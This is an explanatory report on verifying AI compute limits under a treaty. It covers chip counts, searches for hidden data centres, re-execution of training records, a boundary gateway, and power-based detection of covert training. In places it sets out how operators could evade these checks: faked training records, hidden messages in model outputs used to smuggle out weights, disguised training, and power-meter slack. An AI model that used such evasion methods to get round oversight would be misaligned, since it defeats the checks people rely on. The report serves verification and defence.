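
### The count so far

Nobody has a full registry of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI has estimated how many exist and who owns them. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used its data to see what share of the chips outsiders could trace.

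| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Placed in an identified facility | about 3 million | 15% |

Koopmanschap and Barten use chips as their unit, while Epoch AI often converts different chip models to H100-equivalents and adds them up. Inspectors count physical chips, but a compute threshold is about capacity, and one new chip can do the work of two or more H100s. A registry should therefore record both the number of chips and their capacity.

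A determined search would find more than the 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, and it had no power to demand anything. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

An error of only 1 per cent in a count of 20.2 million chips could leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. If these were H100-equivalents working together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. However, a single site with that many H100s would draw at least 200 MW, which is hard to conceal. The same chips would be much less useful for one training run if they were scattered across a thousand server rooms. Inspectors can therefore use a chip count to estimate the most computing power that could be missing, but they need to search for undeclared data centres to judge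 how much of it could be in one place.

### How to search

Analysts can spot data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100s must remove about 10 MW of it. At that scale operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. Yet the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and cooling equipment that large is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

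Smaller sites look ordinary. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need for a training run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
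| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container | 290 days | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten propose 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, as the limit of what satellites can reliably find. Besides the point about cooling, their evidence is Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four sites are weak evidence for a limit, and the test included none between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit will also rise in terms of computing power as chips improve, because satellites detect heat and each new generation of chips does more calculation for the same heat.

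The figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues regard infrared images as promising, since heat is hard to mask, but a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Aircraft get sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a building disguised as ordinary industry.

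Electricity records can reveal a site that looks normal from above. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data centre draws a steady load around the clock. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The upper figure is close to the number of places the IAEA covers, so an inspectorate of similar size could plausibly check every one. Smaller data centres are harder to identify, because a 1 MW load blends in with those of hospitals, hotels and cold stores, and the United States has millions of customers with loads comparable to 100 kW.

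*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, so nobody knows how many ordinary factories inspectors would visit for each undeclared data centre they found. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a state that wanted to hide a site could power it with a dedicated generator.

Suppliers' and financial records are most useful for finding projects that need unusual purchases. Besides chips, a 10,000-chip site needs large transformers, industrial cooling, fast networking and building permits, and each leaves a record with somebody outside the project. A 1,000-chip site uses standard commercial cooling, which buyers can order without attracting attention. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs data. They expect cheats to respond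 by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

The remaining methods depend on people. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six main layers of verification, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they do need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over misuse of customers' money, and three people who had reported the misuse later shared $83 million.

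A simple model shows why insiders are less likely to expose a small site. If each insider has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent with 100 insiders and 10 per cent with 10. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a state can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families, which lowers the chance for everyone at once. Iraq's nuclear programme had some 27,000 staff, yet a defector reached inspectors only after the Gulf War.

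Interviews address one of these obstacles by giving staff a chance to speak to inspectors even if their employer prevents them from making contact themselves. Inspectors could question chip engineers, electricians and researchers separately and compare their accounts. A specialist who could not explain their past six months of work would merit a second interview. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective interviews would be, since that depends on how well accomplices lie. Interviews also reach only people inspectors know about, so a small team with no public record may never be questioned.

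National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, break into networks and intercept messages without anyone's permission. There is no obvious minimum size of site they can find, since a spy in the right ministry could learn of a 100-chip site as easily as a 100,000-chip one. Intercepting a data centre's traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can cut the outside connection. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm an underground site, but only if somebody has already placed them nearby.

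Intelligence is also hard to share. Other countries cannot easily check it, and an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows. The best use of intelligence in a treaty is to help choose where inspectors go, so that what they find there becomes the evidence.

### Why searching fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. The first two get more expensive as a compute threshold falls, but inspectors can still watch and track each chip. Finding hidden sites gets harder because smaller data centres are less conspicuous and resemble more of the buildings around them. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared, draw about 16 kW, as much as six or seven electric kettles, and no satellite or power company could pick them out.

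Good tracking of new chips would shrink any hidden stock over time, since its owners could not replace chips that wore out. But the compute needed for a given capability falls much faster. Suppose a hidden stock loses a fifth of its chips every year. After three years, about half are left. If the compute needed has fallen threefold a year, the remaining chips can reach the capability in about a fourteenth of the time the full stock would have needed at the start. If it has fallen tenfold a year, they need only about a five-hundredth of that time. A state that hid some chips at the start would therefore gain from waiting, unless inspectors found them.

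Spreading computing over many sites makes this worse. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, each at a site below the proposed satellite limit, could together carry out a large run. Coordinating distant sites loses some efficiency, but a state intent on secrecy might accept that.

The search limit also affects which cap an agreement can start with. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the size that satellites might just miss, would take most of a year to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. In that time, inspectors could learn of it from informants, suppliers' records or intelligence agencies. With a cap of 10²⁵ they would have a month. With a cap of 10²⁴ they would have three days, so they would have to find the site before it began training.

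## Checking declared training with records and repeat runs

Inspectors can work out from a count of chips how much an operator could have trained, but to find out what it did train, they have to check its account of each run. Repeating every run in full would double the computation needed for each model. A method that needs less computation, known as proof of learning, comes from computer scientists who wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer keeps detailed records during training, and a checker repeats only a few short stretches. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the method to rules on AI, and later designs keep its basic procedure.

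### Repeating part of a run

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and anything else needed to resume from that point. It also records its code, its settings and the exact order of the training data.
2. The operator gives the inspector a hash of each item. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if anyone alters them, so the operator has committed to one version of events.
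3. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. A small computing facility that both sides trust, with no outside connection, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the recorded steps. This re-execution should arrive at the later checkpoint.
5. If it does, the inspector can use the records to test whether the run obeyed the rule, for example by adding up its FLOP.

The inspector must keep the choice of checkpoints secret until the operator has committed to the whole run. If the inspector announced ten checkpoints one by one during training, the operator would know after the tenth that it could safely fake the rest of the run.

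Even an honest repeat may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies with the chip model, the software and the way the operator divides the work. These small differences grow because each training step starts from the result of the last, so inspectors can get a closer match by repeating short stretches.

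Checkers also need a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept between the declared result and the repeated one. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far the repeated result ended from the declared one, as a fraction of the distance the weights had moved during the stretch. A perfect match scores 0, and a trainer who did no training and submitted the same checkpoint twice scores 1. To set the tolerance, the checker repeated stretches of its own honest run and multiplied the largest error it found by ten.

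This worked less well for an image-recognition network, whose calculations varied so much that some tolerances reached 0.84. In one case the trainer stopped 35 steps into a 50-step stretch, and the fake passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

Tolerances can also be based on the number format, since formats with fewer digits round more coarsely. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines such a tolerance for the calculation with an exact hash match for the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* instead removes the rounding differences between chips. An auditor repeats a disputed run with those differences controlled, then searches for the step at which the two runs begin to differ. The auditor halves the search range with each comparison, so finding one step in a million takes about 20 comparisons.

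### How well the repeats work

Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the few measured tests. They trained small networks of three types, and some of the simulated trainers cheated. The checker repeated ten 50-step stretches of each run. It caught every trainer who had corrupted the training data or tampered with the weight updates, because that kind of cheating affects the whole run.

Trainers who skipped part of the work were harder to catch. Of those who skipped a tenth of the run and faked the records, between 31 and 49 per cent went undetected, depending on the type of network. Between 2 and 4 per cent went undetected after skipping three-tenths, and none after skipping half. The checker also wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of honest runs of the image network. Software that looked only at statistics reported by the trainer did little better than chance at spotting the fakes, so the repeat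 runs were essential.

The largest network had about 500,000 weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of thousands of times more. But the number of stretches that need repeating depends on the share of the run that the trainer faked, and hardly at all on the run's length. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that repeating 29 stretches gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer who faked a tenth of a run. In a run of a million steps, 29 stretches of 50 steps are about 0.15 per cent of the work.

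Saving the checkpoints may cost more. A 90-day run of a million steps, divided into stretches of 50, needs 20,000 checkpoints, or one about every six and a half minutes. If each takes up 5 terabytes, the disks to hold them cost about €1.8 million at early-2026 prices, a small sum for a frontier developer. Pausing thousands of chips that often to save checkpoints could cost more than the disks. Longer stretches need fewer checkpoints but give rounding differences more time to grow.

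A more serious problem is that nobody has shown that convincing training records are hard to fake. Researchers have already built false records that pass proof-of-learning checks and take less computation to produce than honest training. Shavit points out that a state has even more scope to fake records, since it knows the true history of its model and might be willing to spend twice the cost of a forbidden run to disguise it.

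Some forms of cheating are simple to prevent. An operator could cut one long run into several short ones and claim that each began from fresh random weights. The rules can prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number program generates from a short recorded seed. An operator could also submit the records of one run with the model from another. Inspectors can catch this by checking that each stretch of training starts from the weights that the previous one ended with, and that the last stretch ends with the submitted model.

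Shavit also suggests that operators commit to their data before training begins, when they cannot yet know what the later weights will be. This is hard to do for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the model produces the data during training. Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of their later-stage training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed how to test for data and code designed to fool re-execution as an unsolved problem.

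### Records the operator cannot invent

An operator can keep perfect records of a permitted run while leaving a forbidden one unrecorded. Inspectors therefore need some evidence from the hardware, which they can collect from the chips, cables inside the cluster or cables at its boundary.

In Shavit's scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments, copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. The operator must later produce a training record that accounts for each hash. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The chip also signs a statement identifying the software it is running, a process called attestation, much as it signs its reply in a location check.

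Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for tampering. In Shavit's example, the world has 10 million AI chips, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding any run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips that existed in July 2026 and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 46 inspectors. Hashes saved before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation, so the 90 per cent chance applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by using half the limit when they calculate how many chips to sample.

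Baker and colleagues think that on-chip records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the records are reliable only if the chip's owner cannot tamper with it. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Software attacks, however, may leave no damage. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) counts four known vulnerabilities in 2024 alone in SGX, Intel's protected zone for sensitive calculations. One proposal in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is to put beside the AI chip a separate "guarantee processor" that would destroy its own secrets if anyone broke in. Millions of chips already in use have no such processor, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust one designed in America.

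Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, avoid the need to trust the AI chip. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, so taps inside a cluster would capture data from the training itself. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya expects that taps on these cables could record only random samples because the volume of data is enormous. Engineers have yet to show that they can split such fast optical signals reliably under realistic conditions.

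Taps at the boundary have much less to record, because most of a cluster's traffic stays inside it. They record files going in, results coming out, and users' questions and the answers they receive, but not the training. They therefore cannot stop a secret run, but they can make it hard to get the resulting model, or anything it produces, out of the data centre unnoticed.

### A gateway neither side has to trust

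*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed boundary design. The design is for a data centre that serves a language model to customers and has no other connection to the outside world.

1. All traffic passes through the gateway. Customers' messages arrive encrypted, and in the usual arrangement the data centre decrypts them before they reach it.
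2. The gateway removes places to hide a code. Data travel in small packets, each with a header that contains technical details such as a port number. A customer who switched between ports 5000 and 5001 could send one secret bit per request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no message.
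3. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups, for example 100 at a time. It leaves out the headers.
4. The inspector receives only the hashes and notes when each one arrives. The operator keeps the contents.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must give a secure facility the matching contents and the customers' requests behind them. The facility repeats the declared work, hashes the result and compares.

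If the operator had trained a secret model and sent it out, some hashes would correspond to pieces of that model. To pass the check, the operator would have to identify declared work that produced exactly those data.

The inspector worries that the operator has rigged the gateway, and the operator worries that it sends secrets to the inspector. Certifying a single chip to both sides' satisfaction would be very hard. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The design therefore has each side supply its own processors and check the other's through optical splitters, which are simple pieces of fused glass fibre that send a copy of the light down a second cable.

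The operator uses a splitter to read everything the gateway sends to the inspector. It recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the gateway sent nothing else. The hashes then pass through an operator-controlled device that forwards them at regular intervals, so that the inspector's equipment cannot signal through their timing. A second splitter lets the inspector's equipment confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

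The random numbers for the headers also come from both sides. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If inspectors tolerate small rounding differences when they repeat the work, an operator can hide a message in the choice between almost equally likely words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the operator runs every chip at full capacity and controls all the answers.

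Exact repeats would stop the leak. Cankaya argues that they are possible if the operator records the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how work is split between chips and the number of requests handled together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a language model with four billion weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released software for exactly repeatable results in 2026 and reports little loss of speed. Requiring such software would still restrict how operators write and tune their own programs.

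### The arithmetic of random checks

Random checks of records follow the same rule as spot checks of chips against a registry. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and an inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 0.1 per cent of the records false and 3,200 checks, this gives

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. A large data centre therefore needs no more checks than a small one, but hiding the same percentage of records there conceals more computing. The table shows what a cheater could gain in a year at a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, if every record covers the same amount of work.

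| Share of records that are false | Computing this hides in a year | Found by 300 checks | Found by 3,200 checks | Found by 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 26% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3% | 27% | 63% |

The compute threshold therefore determines how many checks inspectors need. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheater at this site could break the limit by hiding less than 0.1 per cent of a year's work, so inspectors would need thousands of checks. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the cheater would have to hide about 8 per cent, which 40 checks would detect about 96 per cent of the time.

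The formula holds only if a check on a false record always exposes it. If half of the false records are good enough to pass, 3,200 checks find the 0.1 per cent cheater only 80 per cent of the time. Honest records can also fail. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about three alarms in every 3,200 checks at a site that follows all the rules. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that if they were too forgiving, a cheater could blame real violations on faults. The two sides would need to test the system together and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

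The formula also doesn't cover work that never entered the records. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips keeps accurate records for 90,000 of them and none for the other 10,000. No record is false, so *p* is zero, and inspectors will find nothing however many records they check. In a year the unrecorded chips could do more than 10²⁶ FLOP of secret training.

Evidence from the hardware narrows this gap. With on-chip logs, inspectors sample from a list of chips, and a chip whose hashes match no declared run reveals an undeclared one. With a gateway, they sample from all the data that left the building, but a secret model kept inside leaves no trace there until someone outside uses it. Cankaya suggests occasionally making the operator fill a machine's memory with random data and prove that all of it is there, which leaves no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for the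 working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

Inspectors can also use power sensors and other outside measurements to compare the total work they have verified with what the chips could have done. These checks don't cover chips in undeclared buildings.

### What engineers have built

By late 2026 the parts were at very different stages of development. Re-execution already had commercial uses. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a system for customers who pay outside companies to train models and want proof that the companies did the work. Those customers are guarding against a supplier that cuts corners, a much weaker opponent than a government.

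The gateway existed only as a design, though engineers have built many of its parts for other purposes. The German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices to record trading traffic, and university researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers on a link carrying 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than the university equipment. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

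Storage looks affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that storing a year of outgoing data would require about €22.5 million of disks, under 1 per cent of the cost of the site. They deliberately assumed very wasteful storage, so the real figure could be far lower. No comparable figure exists for the whole system, but they aim to keep its cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware under inspection, and ideally below 1 per cent.

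Two pilots were under way. In one, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeating some of the work done on them, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking a finished model's answers, to compare the results, so it will provide more evidence about inference than about training.

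The start-up Lucid Computing describes its plan for the other pilot in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid is fitting two servers, with 16 H100s in total, with equipment meant to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The servers are at a government-funded research institute that runs its own workloads. The institute will then try to defeat the equipment by faking attestations, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

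The field's biggest gap is that re-execution systems have not been attacked to find their weaknesses. According to Lucid Computing, a progress review by Amodo found that nobody had started this work, and that the security of the re-execution servers, the safe installation of taps, and physical security and audits were all "not on track". Lucid hopes to have red-teamed results within 18 months, but says that its pilot is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips.

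## Measuring computing from outside the chip

Re-execution tests the records an operator hands over, so it misses work that the operator never recorded. But every calculation uses electricity, which an inspector can measure with a probe clamped around a chip's power cable or a meter on a building's supply. The operator cannot edit those readings afterwards.

Such measurements might show what kind of work the chips are doing, or how much of it. Inspectors need to know the kind of work if an agreement lets a data centre run models but not train them, and the amount if it caps training compute. Researchers tested both uses in 2026 and found that power readings were much better for identifying training than for measuring the amount of computing.

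### Why training has a pattern of its own

A chip that trains a model repeats three phases. In the forward pass, it makes predictions. In the backward pass, it works out how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Then it updates the weights. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) concludes that training uses about three times as much energy per token as running the model, and that no disguise can eliminate this difference unless the training stops.

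The update stands out most. Moving weights in and out of memory probably takes most of that phase, so the chip's power briefly dips.

The power use of a large cluster also rises and falls in a regular cycle, typically about once a second. The chips calculate separately and then exchange results, and none can start the next step until all have finished. As *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, thousands of chips therefore switch between high and low power together, so their swings add up instead of averaging out. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second. The effect also reaches the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion that contained a regular cycle of about two and a half seconds, which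 engineers first mistook for a stability problem.

Inference usually lacks this rhythm. Customers' requests arrive at irregular times, and the software regroups them at every step.

### Telling training from other work

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that software could identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when data centres cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the model or its data.

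They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200, and used them to build a classifier, a program that labels each stretch of readings as training or something else. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. At that rate, a chip that never trains would raise about 86 false alarms a day, because each day contains 2,880 half-minute stretches. Inspectors would therefore have to look for sustained patterns instead of single alarms.

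Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented disguises for training and rebuilt the classifier to catch them. It recognised every disguise it had already seen. To test it against new kinds of disguise, they left each of 20 families out of the classifier's training data in turn and tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 92 per cent. Accuracy was lowest, between 43 and 87 per cent, against simulated cheats who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguises spread over several chips, up to eight.

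These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers can reasonably assume this, because the customers control only their own software. But a state that owns the chips could send inspectors false readings, and the tamper-proof reporting that Rahman and Tajdari call for does not yet exist.

An outside probe avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 other states and tasks, from sorting numbers to sitting idle. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.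 Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 256 times fewer samples, so the method does not depend on very fast equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the remaining one. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, and nobody has yet tried to design a disguise that evades the rule.

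The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days, which would give informants and inspectors more time to find it. A government might still accept the delay if it had spare chips.

### Checking for anything undeclared

Both classifiers need examples of training, and they do worst on disguises that those examples don't include. In November, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does only the work its operator has declared. A monitoring program then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from this recording, so nobody has to predict how a cheat would disguise training.

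Kimpson recorded the electrical current of one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of reading users' questions, generating answers and sitting idle. Across five kinds of disguise, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted five seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip remains uncertain. The test also used one small model, with 168 million weights, and the simulated cheats did not adapt to the monitor.

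The weak point is the reference recording. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor raises alarms whenever that work runs. These false alarms are a nuisance, but inspectors notice them, whereas other mistakes are harder to spot. When Kimpson used one kind of declared work to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the main reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on the declared work. A small amount of training mixed into the recording could have a similar effect, and a cheat would have a strong incentive to try this.

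Inspectors therefore have to control how they make the recording, and they should later run some training themselves to see whether the monitor flags it. That test can mislead, because in one case the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed a disguised version. Recording on a single day is also not enough. When references were made from a few minutes of work on one day, the monitor flagged an average of 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a reference warhead, because they must first establish that the reference is genuine.

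Kimpson's monitor reacted to scientific calculations just as it did to training, so an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Under an agreement requiring operators to declare all their work, an alarm would be a reason to ask questions, like a discrepancy in a uranium account. The method would suit a data centre that repeats a few standard tasks. In a public cloud, where thousands of customers run whatever they like, the monitor would need a very large reference set or would raise constant alarms.

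### How much computing a power reading can hide

A cap requires a number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide from an inspector with a perfect power meter. They start from a simple sum:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

Overhead is the electricity used for anything except calculation, such as keeping an idle chip switched on. The meter measures only the total. To calculate the number of operations, inspectors would have to subtract the overhead and divide by the energy per operation, which varies. On the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, it varied about 13-fold with the number format, because arithmetic with fewer digits takes less energy. It also varied nearly twofold depending on the values in the data, because multiplying by zero switches few transistors.

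Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the declared work took place and that it used the usual 16-bit format. They still don't know exactly how much energy it needed, so they have to accept any total up to

declared operations × highest energy per operation + highest overhead.

A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the difference on hidden work:

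hidden operations = (declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per operation) + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

On the A100, the declared work cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the cheapest hidden work cost 0.51. The overhead could vary by 41 watts. With both amounts of work written as shares of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, the energy limit becomes

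hidden share = 2.14 × declared share + 0.26.

More declared work therefore provides more cover, but it also leaves the chip less time for anything else. Hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast, so the time limit is

hidden share = 2 × (1 − declared share).

A cheat can hide the most work where the two limits meet, at a declared share of 0.42. At that point, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of everything the chip could have done in the declared format.

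This figure probably overstates the danger. It holds only if a cheater can reach every favourable extreme at once, and the hidden operations that use the least energy are multiplications by zero, which produce nothing useful. If the hidden work used a 16-bit format, as frontier training usually does, the limit would be 0.66.

To test how much work a real chip could hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran two schedules that used almost the same energy, one with hidden work and one without. The schedule with hidden work devoted 0.41 of the chip's capacity to it and still passed the inspector's test. The true maximum therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is about the share of full speed that an ordinary training run achieves, though the hidden work in this test was simple filler and trained no model.

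More information lowers the limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 shares to a site with 100,000 H100s. It is only a rough guide because nobody has measured those shares at such a site.

| What inspectors know or assume | Largest share that could be hidden | Operations hidden in a year at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
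| Also the energy the declared work needs, from re-execution | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Also that hidden work resembles real language-model calculations | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Also that the chip was never cold and empty | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The step to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage and so more energy per operation. No reliable way to check the clock speed is ready for use, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's frequency. Without such a check, re-execution lowers the limit only to about 1. The last two rows rest largely on assumptions about how a cheat would behave. Those assumptions are plausible for someone training a language model, but an inspector cannot confirm them by measurement.

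Even if every condition held, the operator of the site in the table could hide enough work in a year to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator of a site with 10,000 chips could hide a tenth as much, which would be under the cap. An energy total can therefore help enforce a fairly high cap at a small site, but it is too imprecise to enforce a low cap or to monitor the largest data centres.

The meter works much better on chips that an operator says are idle. If the declared share is zero, the formula allows a hidden share of at most 0.26, or about 0.05 if the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. This would help catch an operator who leaves some chips out of the records, because those chips would draw far too much power to be idle.

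### From one chip to thousands

Almost all of these measurements come from single chips, and the largest test used eight, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, probes on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate one by one. That rate is based on a single alarm, so it could be badly wrong. If inspectors put probes on only a random sample of chips, the operator would see which chips had them and train on the others. Inspectors could instead record every chip and choose afterwards which recordings to study.

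Metering the power supply to a rack or a whole building would be simpler, and should make the shared rhythm of training easier to detect. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 per cent, but *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses measurements from a large cluster in which power falls by about 30 per cent each time the chips exchange results.

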